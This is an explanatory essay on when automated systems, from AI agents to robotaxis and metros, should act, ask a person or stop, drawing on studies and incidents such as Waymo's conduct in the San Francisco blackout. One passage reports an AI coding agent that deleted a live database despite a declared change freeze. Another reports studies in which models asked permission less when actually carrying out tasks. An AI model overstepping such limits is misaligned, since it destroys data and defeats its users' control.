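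Those figures come from showing a model a proposed action and asking what it would do. When Pochampally gave the models tools and had them carry out 48 of the tasks, all ten asked less often. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5 per cent to 4.2 per cent. Some of this difference may be harmless, because the models no longer saw the proposed action and could choose a safer one. The test also changed the response format and never mentioned permission, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Even so, a model's answers about hypothetical actions are poor evidence of how often it will ask when carrying out a task.

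How often the models should have asked is harder to determine, because the three computer-science students who supplied the reference answers agreed with one another only moderately. In scenarios where most of the students would not have gone ahead, the models went ahead 20 to 59 per cent of the time. Neither study tested GPT-6 Astra.

Written rules helped considerably. When a policy stated which actions needed approval, the three models that Pochampally tested made the right choice 97 to 100 per cent of the time. An organisation should therefore write down which actions it already knows need approval, and rely on the agent's judgement only for the rest, including novel situations.

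Agents also have to ask questions that people can answer usefully. Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action" to every question the agents asked. This was enough for 97.5 per cent of simple requests for permission, but only a third of questions about timing led to action. A hurried person who approves everything may not give an agent the information it needs to decide what to do.

### Stopping can be the worst decision

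A system that can neither decide nor get an answer needs a *fallback*, an action it takes in the meantime. For a robot or a car, this is usually to stop. Designers can easily overlook that stopping is also a decision. A stopped vehicle still occupies a particular place, and things continue to happen around it.

Suppose a car meets a damaged barrier at a level crossing and can't tell whether there is room to pass. Driving on has a 10 per cent chance of causing damage valued at 100, so the expected loss is 10. A remote operator would take 30 seconds to answer. If the car is waiting short of the tracks, the total loss from asking is 2.5, as in the first example, so the car should ask.

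Now suppose the car has already stopped on the tracks. A train at 100 kilometres an hour covers more than 800 metres in the 30 seconds. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a train arrives in that time, and a collision would cost 10,000, the wait alone has an expected cost of 100. The uncertainty about the barrier is the same as before, but the car should now drive on.

The example also shows why a car should ask early. Before the crossing it can stop at little risk, but a few metres later it can't. A careful driver won't enter a crossing until there is room to leave it. A car can follow the same rule at crossings on its map, but elsewhere it has to predict when it might soon need to stop somewhere dangerous.

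Stopping can also endanger people outside the car. Suppose an automated car meets a fire engine in a narrow street, can't interpret the firefighters' gestures, and stops to request help. Its passengers are safe and it has hit nothing, so its log may record a successful fallback, even though the car is keeping the engine from reaching a fire. If the designers counted only collisions and harm to passengers, their loss function omitted harm to the people in the burning building.

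Designers can give a self-driving car several fallbacks, such as driving off rail tracks before stopping, or reversing to let a fire engine through. The car then has to recognise which one fits the situation, but it may need a fallback because it doesn't recognise the situation. A single fixed fallback avoids this problem but will sometimes be wrong.

A fallback can also fail for many cars at once, as when a mobile network goes down and every car that depends on remote help loses it. One car stopped in a traffic lane is a nuisance, but 100 may block every route to a hospital.

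A computer network may have no equivalent of pulling over. If no one answers the hospital playbook's query about the 2 a.m. copy, isolating the server may lose the records, and leaving it connected may let a thief take them. The playbook could slow the transfer to a tenth of its speed while it waits. In that time a thief would copy only a tenth as much, but so would an engineer trying to save the records from failing disks.

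### Approving actions in advance

Some decisions must be made too quickly for a system to ask a person first. In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) describe an electricity grid that may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds, while authorisation procedures take minutes or longer. They argue that people must instead decide what the system may do when they design it, and use its records to check its actions afterwards.

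An *action envelope* is one way to decide whether a machine should act, ask or stop. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) defines it as a class of actions that an accountable person approves in advance, with limits on how the machine may use them. The organisation must be able to reverse each action within a time it can tolerate. The machine takes these actions without asking, and people audit them later. Any other action must wait for approval, and if it can't wait, the machine may not take it.

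Ghanem would let a machine block a suspicious internet address if the block expires automatically. The machine could isolate a working server on its own only if the organisation has tested an automatic way to restore it. Otherwise, it would need approval each time. Only a person could change the envelope.

The envelope works by limiting *L*, so it doesn't need a good estimate of *p*. Suppose the loss from wrongly isolating a laptop for 15 minutes is 2, and the other numbers are the same as in the first example. The threshold for asking is then 1 per cent + 1.5/2, or 76 per cent. The machine can therefore be wrong about most of the laptops it isolates and still be justified in not asking. This is very useful in a new situation, where the machine's estimate of *p* may be badly wrong but the limit on the loss may still hold.

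One incident shows why being able to undo an agent's actions matters more than giving it instructions. Ghanem reports that in 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a live database even though its user had declared a freeze on changes. The data could be restored because the platform had kept a snapshot. The company then separated test data from live data, improved its tools for undoing changes, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

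The weakness of the envelope is that unforeseen circumstances can make an action irreversible. The hospital can reconnect a server after 15 minutes, but it can't get the records back if the disks fail in the meantime. A user can recover a file from the bin for 30 days, but someone who is away for six weeks will return too late. Yazdinejad and colleagues note that isolating a substation may disrupt neighbouring systems. Switching it back on doesn't undo that disruption.

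Actions that are harmless one at a time can also do harm together, as with the playbook whose false alarms disconnected half a network. If the alarms continue, the machine may renew each isolation as it expires. The envelope therefore needs a limit on the total, such as 20 laptops isolated at once and one renewal each, after which the machine has to ask.

Ghanem accepts that actions in physical systems often can't be reversed. A car can back out of a closed lane, but it can't undo a collision with a road worker. For such systems the envelope may contain little more than slowing down and stopping, and even these are not always safe, as the level crossing example shows. Forbidding irreversible actions doesn't solve the problem either, since sometimes only an irreversible action would prevent the harm.

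Audits can reveal some of these mistakes if the auditor looks beyond the machine's log. The log may show that a laptop was offline for 15 minutes and then reconnected. That looks like a successful reversal, but only the nurse who was using the laptop can say whether a patient missed a dose.

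## Who answers, what they know and how many they can answer

The rule for deciding whether to ask uses the authority's error rate, *q*, and the loss from waiting for its answer, *d*. Both depend on whom the machine asks, and the wait also depends on how many other machines are asking at once.

### Three reasons to escalate

The three reasons to escalate a question to someone are that they have more information, more skill or the right to decide. A senior doctor who knows the patient, has treated many similar cases and runs the ward meets all three, but for many of the questions that machines escalate, no single person does.

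| Authority | More information than the machine? | More skill? | Right to decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer closing a road | Yes; knows why it is closed | Not at driving | Yes |
| Remote agent looking through a robotaxi's cameras | Usually not | Often, at interpreting odd scenes | Only to advise |
| Manager who ordered the emergency copy of the hospital's records | Yes; gave the order | Not at spotting intruders | Yes |
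| Specialist in malicious software | No; reads the same logs | Yes | Not to disconnect intensive care |
| Electricity company's outage map | Yes | No | No |

An authority of the wrong kind may be no help. In a Highway Patrol traffic break, for example, a remote agent sees the same swerving patrol car as the robotaxi. The agent may guess what the swerving means sooner, but doesn't know the reason for it either.

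### Common problems at the bottom, rare ones at the top

*Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), by the economist Luis Garicano, models how an organisation should divide up skill. Workers meet problems, some much more common than others. Learning to solve a problem takes time and effort, and so does answering somebody else's question. The most efficient arrangement is for workers to learn the most common problems and pass the rest to a smaller group of helpers, who learn the next most common and pass on what they can't solve. Teaching every worker to solve the rare problems would be wasteful because most would never use the knowledge, whereas an expert who receives the rare problems of several hundred workers uses it every day.

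Suppose each worker meets one problem an hour, solves a fraction *F* of them, and takes the rest to a helper, who spends *h* hours on each. A worker then takes up *h*(1 − *F*) of a helper's time, so one helper can serve 1/(*h*(1 − *F*)) workers. If a question takes 12 minutes (*h* = 0.2) and workers solve 90 per cent of problems themselves, each helper can serve 50 workers. If conditions change and workers can solve only half their problems, each helper can serve 10, and the organisation needs five times as many helpers.

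The model also predicts that workers will solve more problems themselves when learning gets easier, and that they will learn less and ask more when asking gets easier.

The model assumes that the mix of problems is known and that workers recognise the problems they can't solve. Both assumptions are weak in an open environment. The hospital robot that was 97 per cent sure a guide dog was a trolley would never have referred the problem to a higher level.

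Many *security operations centres*, the teams that monitor an organisation's network, have tiers like Garicano's. First-tier analysts sort the alerts and close the harmless ones. Second-tier analysts investigate the rest, and third-tier specialists take apart unfamiliar malicious programs or search for intruders whom no alert has revealed.

Suppose a centre gets 1,000 alerts a day, nearly all of them false alarms. At five minutes each, the first tier needs 83 hours of work, or 11 people on eight-hour shifts. If the first tier passes on 50 alerts that take an hour each, the second tier needs seven people. If the second tier passes on five that take a day each, the third tier needs five specialists. Without tiers, all 23 people would need the specialists' training.

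An intruder who makes an attack look routine can keep the alert in the first tier, where an analyst who has five minutes to review it closes it. The centre can have third-tier staff recheck a random sample of closed alerts, though a sample will usually miss a single break-in.

The tiers also rank people only by skill. When a question requires information or authority that the centre's staff lack, they need phone numbers for people outside the centre who can be reached at any hour.

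### How a robotaxi gets help

Waymo's arrangements also have levels. The car handles most situations itself and puts some questions to remote agents. A smaller response team deals with crashes and the emergency services, and roadside crews fetch cars that can't continue. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a typical question arises at a construction site where the cones are in an unusual pattern:

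1. The car asks an agent which lane the cones are meant to close.
2. The agent looks at live pictures from the car's outside cameras and a 3D image of what the car has detected, and can rewind to see what happened before.
3. The agent answers the question, tells the car to use a particular lane, or draws a path for it to consider.
4. The car compares the answer with what it detects and either uses it or rejects it.

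The car keeps assessing the scene while it waits, and Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of these situations without help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that agents respond to requests for help and don't watch the cars continuously. They therefore can't correct a car that misjudges a scene with high confidence and sends no request, such as one that drives into a coned-off lane.

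In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half the agents were in Arizona and Michigan and the rest were in the Philippines. Only the response team, which is in the United States, could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

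An operator's distance from the car matters less for giving advice than it would for steering. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. A quarter of a second makes little difference to someone working out which lane is closed. The delay could matter more at Tesla, whose operators may drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

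Waymo maintains that the car is in control at all times. Philip Koopman is an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he calls the agents drivers "in a very real sense", though he accepts that they don't operate the cars fully by remote control.

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 supports his view. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes an empty Waymo that stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while children were boarding, but nobody was hurt.

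The car was right to stop for the bus, but it drove on after a one-word reply from an agent who was watching the street through its cameras. Five human drivers also passed the bus. All seven companies that Markey questioned said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but this car followed it. The investigators haven't determined why the agent was wrong. A lag of a fraction of a second probably doesn't explain the mistake, because the bus had its arms out the whole time.

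We can't infer from one wrong answer how often agents are wrong, because nobody outside the companies knows how many questions agents answer. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff help the cars.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The main outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no electricity (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city.

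Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. But a car sometimes also requested confirmation from a remote agent that it was safe to go, and waited at the intersection for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and that they had worked well in smaller outages.

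Waymo (2026) says in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars had no notable problems in the first few hours of the power outage, in the early afternoon. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal and agents took longer to answer, so some cars waited at dark intersections. At 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and began parking the cars or calling them back to their depots.

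Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the 829 cars that spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that counted as needing outside help. In over 96 per cent of those stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as traffic jams. The figure is for stops, not cars, and some cars stopped more than once, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transport agency SFCTA both report it as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

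Most of what is known about the effects comes from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments. They found reports of 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. An ambulance stopped behind a disabled Waymo arrived 40 minutes late, and a city transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency thinks these records leave out many incidents because staff were busy with the emergency.

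Waymo's phone line for emergency services was overloaded at the same time. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The 911 centre was taking about 40 per cent more calls than on an average day. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive.

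During a fire near Grant Avenue, the escalation routes let a Waymo car contact a remote agent but gave the fire department, which knew where the fire was and had the right to clear the street, no effective way to reach the car. The city sent driverless-car companies a message to avoid the area at 5:32 p.m. and another at 5:37, but the car still blocked Grant Avenue in front of a fire crew. A dispatcher called at 5:43 to have it removed and was still on hold ten minutes later. At a hearing in March, the city's emergency and fire departments recommended connecting the city's messages directly to Waymo's software, but the company's representative would not commit to it.

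The backlog that Waymo later described explains the slow answers without a lost mobile connection, which some experts had first suspected. Koopman told Fortune that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. His diagnosis seems right to the extent that dark signals were within the cars' specification. Waymo hadn't prepared for so many cars sending requests about them at once.

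### What the cars didn't know

Waymo has since built a way to mark a region as blacked out, which it says gives the cars more context and reduces requests. This suggests that the cars had lacked information, among other things. A simplified calculation shows why this information would help.

Suppose that on a normal day one signal in 10,000 is dark, and that a car misreads one working signal in 10,000 as dark. When the car reads a signal as dark, the signal is about equally likely to be dark or working, so asking is sensible. Now suppose the car is told that it is in a blackout where half the signals are out. After the same reading, the signal is 99.99 per cent likely to be dark. The car's cameras and skill have not changed, but it no longer has a good reason to ask.

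A remote agent who saw one intersection through one car's cameras was poorly placed to supply this information. The fleet as a whole provided better evidence. Waymo had detected some dark signals by noon, and each one a car crossed was further evidence that the next would be dark too. But each car sent a request about its own intersection, so people answered nearly the same question again and again.

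Even if a car had been told that the signal was dark, it would have had to predict whether the other drivers would take turns, which may be hard on a street that is already jammed.

### A queue of 1,000 cars

When many machines depend on the same few people, a city can go from an ordinary afternoon to blocked streets even if no single request is unusual. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis and 25 remote operators, or one operator for every 40 cars, which is close to Waymo's ratio. Each request takes an operator one minute, and the car stands still until it gets an answer. The operators can give at most 25 × 60 = 1,500 answers an hour. The request rates below are invented because the companies keep theirs secret.

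At one request per hour of driving, the fleet makes about 1,000 requests an hour, and the operators are busy 67 per cent of the time. If requests arrive independently and answer times vary randomly around an average of one minute, about 4 per cent of requests wait for a free operator, and those wait seven seconds on average.

At six requests per hour of driving, 1,000 moving cars would make 6,000 requests an hour. The operators fall behind, and more cars stand still. Standing cars make no new requests, so the number of requests drops until it matches the number of answers. If *M* cars are moving,

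6 × *M* = 1,500, so *M* = 250.

The other 750 cars are stopped, waiting for answers. Together they get 1,500 answers an hour, so each waits 750/1,500 of an hour, or 30 minutes. A car drives for ten minutes, waits for 30, and repeats this until the blackout ends or somebody takes it off the road.

If the whole fleet is moving at first, about 470 cars are stopped after ten minutes and over 700 after half an hour. If the lights then come back on and the rate drops to one request an hour again, the operators need about 50 minutes to clear the backlog, unless the cars can withdraw requests that no longer matter.

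The operators are fully occupied at about 1.5 requests an hour, so the fleet gets into trouble well before the rate reaches six. When they are busy 67 per cent of the time, a rise of about half in the request rate takes up all their remaining time, which is less room than a manager may expect.

To keep up with six requests an hour, the company would need 91 operators instead of 25. Withdrawing cars is much cheaper. At that rate 25 operators can support about 275 cars, so if the company withdrew the other 725 at the start, it would still have 250 moving and only 25 stopped at any moment. This is a good argument for Koopman's advice to suspend service early. Waymo now has an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, which should let it withdraw cars sooner.

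The third option is to reduce the number of questions. If marking the blackout on the map cut the rate from six an hour to one, the original 25 operators would be enough.

### Why the questions come together

If the requests were independent of one another and averaged 1,000 an hour, the standard deviation of the hourly count would be only about 32 (the square root of 1,000). An hour with 1,500 requests would be almost 16 standard deviations above average, which would practically never happen by chance. A company that assumed independence when planning its staffing could feel very safe.

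But the cause of a novel situation often affects many machines. One substation fire turned off traffic lights all over San Francisco, and cars with the same software tend to request help with the same things.

Cars waiting for an answer can also lead to more questions. Photographs from the blackout show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that someone may have to free certain cars before others can move, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case. He has observed other companies sort and assign requests badly, which can increase delays even more than a staff shortage would, and he speculates that this may apply to Waymo. Waymo told the city in March that it had created a system for prioritizing problems.

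The same event can also occupy the people who respond to it. Firefighters were freeing residents from lifts while also pushing for Waymos to move. Waymo had begun returning cars to a depot at about 3 p.m. because its own buildings had lost power.

Dozens of Waymos also stalled on 4 July 2026, in the traffic after the Golden Gate Bridge fireworks. According to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026), several ran out of battery. Those cars needed a truck, so more remote agents wouldn't have helped them.

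Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case" because California loses power all the time. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she called on the federal government to make companies keep backup remote staff for such events. She and Koopman would both add permit conditions as fleets grow. The effect of fleet size on the queue supports their position. A fleet ten times as large, with ten times as many operators, would run just as smoothly on ordinary days but could leave 7,500 cars standing in a blackout instead of 750.

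### How well people answer

An operator who is free to answer at once may still answer badly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained several reasons in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which draws mainly on industrial plants. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which tends to be the hardest. The operator then gets less practice and loses skill. Someone who hasn't been running the process also needs time to find out what state it is in. Bainbridge noted that after about half an hour, people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. She also argued that the most reliable systems may need the best-trained operators, because these operators almost never get to practise.

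A remote agent who answers questions all day avoids some of this. The work keeps the agent alert, and repetition improves their reading of odd arrangements of cones. But each question comes from a street the agent wasn't looking at a moment ago, and the agent gets this practice on common questions.

The person behind the wheel of a Level 3 car is in a worse position, because they may have to drive after doing nothing for an hour. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long drivers take to resume control. They had 26 people ride in a simulator at 70 miles an hour and asked them to take over when there was no emergency. The median time was 4.6 seconds, or about 140 metres at that speed, for people with nothing else to do, and 6.1 seconds, or about 190 metres, for people who had been busy with another task. The slowest person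 took nearly 26 seconds, or about 800 metres.

*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies, found that people take over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they are holding a phone or tablet. But these experiments mostly measure when drivers take the controls, which can be before they understand why they need to. A driver alerted ten seconds before a lane closure may take over in time but still not have noticed the cones.

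Even a person with plenty of time can simply accept what the machine suggests, which psychologists call *automation bias*. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 breast scans to standard categories. Each scan came with a suggestion supposedly from an AI system, and the researchers made 12 of these suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced the figures were 82 and 46 per cent, so they still chose the wrong category for more than half of the scans with wrong suggestions.

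Training people to use AI may not be enough to stop them from relying on its mistaken advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. Those who got sound advice on every case scored 85 per cent on average, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three cases scored 73 per cent.

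Both experiments compare bad advice with good advice, so they leave open how the doctors would have done without any. But they show that a person who reviews a machine's answer isn't an independent check on it. If the machine errs in 5 per cent of cases and the reviewer catches 46 per cent of those errors, 2.7 per cent of cases are still wrong, even if the reviewer never changes a correct answer to a wrong one. If the reviewer catches 20 per cent of the errors, 4 per cent of cases are still wrong.

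An organisation can ask the reviewer to answer before seeing the machine's suggestion. It can also include cases with known answers to measure how many errors reviewers catch, which gives an estimate of *q* for those kinds of case.

The company could also require a second opinion. Suppose a remote agent wrongly tells a car to pass a school bus one time in 100. If the car moves only when two agents independently tell it to, the error rate falls to one in 10,000. But getting a second opinion on every question doubles the work. In the queue above, 1,000 requests an hour would need 2,000 answers, but the operators can give only 1,500, so the fleet would jam on an ordinary day. The company would have to save second opinions for the answers that could do the most harm, such as permission to move near children.

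### When another system should answer

The authority can be another machine. If a car needs a fact that is in a database, such as which districts have no power, having a person look it up and type the answer only adds delay and mistakes. Software can send the same fact to 1,000 cars as quickly as to one. Software is the better authority when it has more complete information than the asker and the answer doesn't involve a choice someone must be accountable for.

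Each answer then affects many more machines. If an agent misjudges one intersection, one car may go when it shouldn't, but marking the wrong district as blacked out makes every car there too likely to classify a signal as dark. With the figures used earlier, the cars would misread one working signal in 10,000 and treat it as a four-way stop without human review. A person should therefore confirm the boundaries, which takes one decision instead of thousands.

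Under the act-or-ask rule, a better-informed system may also be the right one to make decisions that a human already makes. In the school bus case, for example, the car might have been a better judge than the agent, but the figures needed to check this aren't public.

### Where the law requires a person

Lawmakers sometimes require human involvement. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. Exceptions exist for contracts, consent and specific laws. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, present their case and contest the decision.

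This right doesn't depend on whether a human would decide more accurately. A rejected applicant may want to present a fact that the form had no space for, which concerns information, or may want someone to answer for the refusal, which concerns the right to decide.

If the human only approves what the computer produced, the safeguard offers little protection. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that the agency's automated score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender therefore can't escape the rule on automated decisions just by having an employee sign the letter.

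The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Makers will have to design these systems so that people can oversee them, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. For systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other physical traits, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This provides a second opinion, as in the school-bus example, and the organisation using the system will need enough staff for it.

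KQED reports that a 2024 California law, AB 1777, requires robotaxi operators, from 1 July 2026, to staff a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds. The longest call during the blackout lasted more than 50 minutes. To meet the limit in the next blackout, Waymo needs either staff who won't be tied up by requests from its cars or enough warning to bring in more people.

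Thirty seconds is only the time it takes to reach a person, but the ambulance needed the road cleared. The fire department's deputy chief of operations told the March hearing that remote staff sometimes can't move a stalled car even after firefighters reach them, so the firefighters have to move it themselves.

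## Changing the environment so that full automation works

More remote staff, a faster phone line and better-informed software all help with an unforeseen case after it has arisen. Another approach is to change the surroundings so that fewer such cases arise. The hospital could send medicines between wards by pneumatic tube, as many hospitals do, instead of teaching its delivery robot about dogs, planks and collapsed patients. A capsule inside a tube won't encounter any of these, so it doesn't need to recognise them.

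### Enveloping and environmental control

The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Children of the Fourth Revolution* (2011), calls changing the environment to suit the machine *enveloping*. Robot engineers use the word *envelope* for the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. Floridi's example is a dishwasher, which has its envelope built in. It can't recognise a plate, but it works because the racks hold the plates where the water will hit them and the door keeps everything else out.

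Floridi claimed that enveloping had spread from appliances and factories into all of everyday life. He argued that if driverless vehicles were getting around with less trouble, this was because their surroundings had become more suitable for limited machines, not because the machines had become intelligent. He also warned that people may have to adjust to their technology because that is sometimes the only way to make it work. Dishwasher owners already do this in a small way when they wash wooden spoons by hand.

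The economist David Autor describes a similar strategy, *environmental control*, in his 2015 essay *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* People can't state the rules for much of what they do, such as recognising a face, so programmers can't write those rules into a machine. Autor sees two ways around this. Machine learning infers the rules from examples, while environmental control simplifies the setting until an inflexible machine can work in it.

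Autor's claim is about what engineers can do, and dishwashers are enough to prove it. Floridi makes a stronger claim about why automation has succeeded in practice, and it fits some machines better than others. Waymo's cars drive on streets that nobody rebuilt for them, and they rely heavily on machine learning to interpret what they encounter. But Waymo also maps its streets in detail before it offers rides, which leaves the cars much less to work out. Autor made the same point about Google's early cars, which compared their sensor readings with maps that people had prepared by hand.

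### Driverless metros

Metros are the most successful large example of physical separation. Rail engineers call train operation with no staff on board *Grade of Automation 4*. *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a survey by the international public transport association UITP, reports that metro automation began in 1981 and that 60 cities had at least one Grade 4 line by the end of 2023. These lines covered 2,279 kilometres, or 11 per cent of the world's metro network.

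On a typical modern line, the system replaces the driver in four steps:

1. Each train reports its position to a control system by radio.
2. The control system sends back a point that the train must not pass, which depends on where the train ahead is.
3. A computer on board works out the highest speed from which the train can still stop before that point, and brakes if the train is going faster.
4. At a station, the train stops with its doors opposite a second set of doors on the platform. It can leave only when sensors confirm that both sets have closed.

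None of these steps deals with a person on the track. A train travelling at 72 kilometres an hour and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs 200 metres to stop, so even a perfect detector can't save someone who falls 50 metres ahead of the train. Platform doors prevent such falls. Community of Metros' *Metro Automation*, a summary of research by a group of metro operators, identifies people entering the track area as the highest risk to passengers. UITP (2020) found platform doors at 77 per cent of stations on automated lines. The main alternative to doors is a system that detects intruders on the track.

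Paris converted Line 4, which is over a century old, while passengers kept using it. Driverless trains shared the line with ordinary ones from September 2022 to December 2023. According to RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study, the line used to deliver 91 per cent of its planned peak service and now delivers 102 per cent. Trespass incidents fell to zero in 2024, though the platform doors would have kept people off the track even if the trains still had drivers. RATP Dev belongs to the group that runs the line and sells its expertise in automated metros, so it has an interest in these figures.

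The company's account of the pandemic is better evidence of what removing drivers achieves. Staff shortages cut off-peak service in Paris by up to 50 per cent, while the automated Lines 1 and 14 ran normally.

These lines still need people. Controllers supervise the trains, and station staff help passengers, do light maintenance and respond to incidents. RATP Dev says all-night operation in particular requires "strong human capabilities" for when automation reaches its limits. Smoke in a tunnel or a passenger having a heart attack would be such a case, because the metro has closed the environment for driving trains but not for looking after passengers.

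### What London would have paid

In August 2020, Transport for London completed a business case for converting the Underground to driverless trains, and it was leaked to the train drivers' union. Transport Network's *Driverless London Underground offers 'poor value for money'* reports a capital cost of over £7 billion. Extra revenue and lower running costs would have recovered only about a fifth of that, leaving a net cost of £5.6 billion.

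Hawkins (2020), in *Driverless Trains on London Underground*, explains that London's deep lines run through narrow tubes without walkways, some stations are far apart, and many platforms are curved, with large gaps between platform and train. TfL therefore expected to keep an attendant on board to help passengers and deal with problems, which would have cancelled most of the savings on staff. Batchelor (2020), in *Driverless Tube trains 'would cost £7bn and still require onboard operator'*, adds that maintaining the extra safety systems would have offset the savings further. Paris's Line 1 has shallow tunnels and mostly straight platforms, and according to TfL's document, converting the line would pay for itself in 15 years.

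Much of the benefit to London's passengers would have come from platform doors, level boarding and devices that fill the gap between train and platform, all of which TfL could install while keeping its drivers. TfL's separate estimate for platform doors on the Piccadilly line appears to be £274 million for 99 platforms, or about £2.8 million each. More than a third of that is for levelling and strengthening the platforms.

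The service would also have lost some speed, because at each stop the gap fillers have to extend and withdraw and the platform doors open and close. Suppose trains run every 100 seconds, or 36 an hour, and this adds five seconds at the busiest station. The line can then run only 34 trains an hour. But TfL expected better reliability and faster recovery from disruption, which would make up for some of this.

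Some stretches would have stayed open. Platform doors have to line up with the train's doors, so TfL can't fit them where different types of train use the same platform, as on the Metropolitan line to Amersham and the District line to Richmond. In a reply that the blog clondoner92 (2026) reproduces, TfL gives a similar reason for leaving the Bakerloo line out of its driverless plans. The line shares its route with other services north of Queen's Park, so trains from a driverless section would have to stop at the boundary to take on a driver.

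A later study led by the government's own Department for Transport put the cost at billions of pounds for each line, according to CiTTi Magazine. This makes it less likely that TfL overestimated the costs because the prime minister wanted to impose the project on it. The later figure is higher than £7 billion for the whole network would suggest, perhaps because it includes new trains and signalling. In November 2024 the mayor, Sadiq Khan, said that the work "shouldn't be progressed any further", according to the BBC's *No driverless Tubes, London mayor says*. The Independent reports that he added that conversion is most practicable when a line is getting new trains, signalling and platform doors anyway. It is much cheaper to close an environment while building it, and RATP Dev says driverless operation is increasingly the standard choice for new lines.

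### Limits on place and time

A *geofence* is a boundary defined in software. A robotaxi compares its position with an area marked on its map and plans only routes that stay inside it. The operator can also limit the hours of service. A geofence costs almost nothing to draw, and the operator can redraw it within hours, as Waymo did each time it withdrew its cars from freeways.

A geofence is cheap because it only restricts where the car can go. Unlike platform doors, which keep people away from the train, it doesn't keep a child, a fallen tree or a Highway Patrol car out of the area. It can exclude only surprises tied to particular places or times, such as snow on mountain roads. The car has to handle all other surprises itself, everywhere in its operational design domain.

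The main drawback is that the service can't offer trips that start or end outside the boundary. If 80 per cent of journeys start inside the boundary, 80 per cent end inside it, and the two are independent, the service can offer only 64 per cent of them. The true share is probably higher because many trips are short, but the company could still lose a lot of business if an airport is just outside the boundary.

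### Standard inputs and rules for other people

In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva Systems, whose robots carry shelves around a warehouse. Each robot has a camera underneath that reads coded markers on the floor, so it can find its position without recognising anything else in the building. It drives under a shelf unit, lifts it and takes it to a worker. The robot handles only shelf units of a standard design, because the worker picks out the individual items, which can be as different as a toothbrush and a teddy bear.

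Shipping containers make cranes easier to automate by standardizing what they lift. Dockers used to handle sacks, barrels and crates individually. A modern crane locks onto standard fittings at the corners of a steel box, whatever is inside. Irregular goods still have to be packed, but this now happens elsewhere, at the sender's expense. Cargo that doesn't fit in a container, such as a wind turbine blade, has to be transported another way.

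An authority can also impose rules on everyone else. If an aviation regulator closes a block of airspace to other aircraft, a drone surveying a power line there has far less need to recognise and avoid them, though birds can still enter. The closure helps the drone's operator but inconveniences other pilots, who have to fly around the block. An air ambulance may need to cross it, so somebody still has to be able to grant exceptions.

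### Allow-lists

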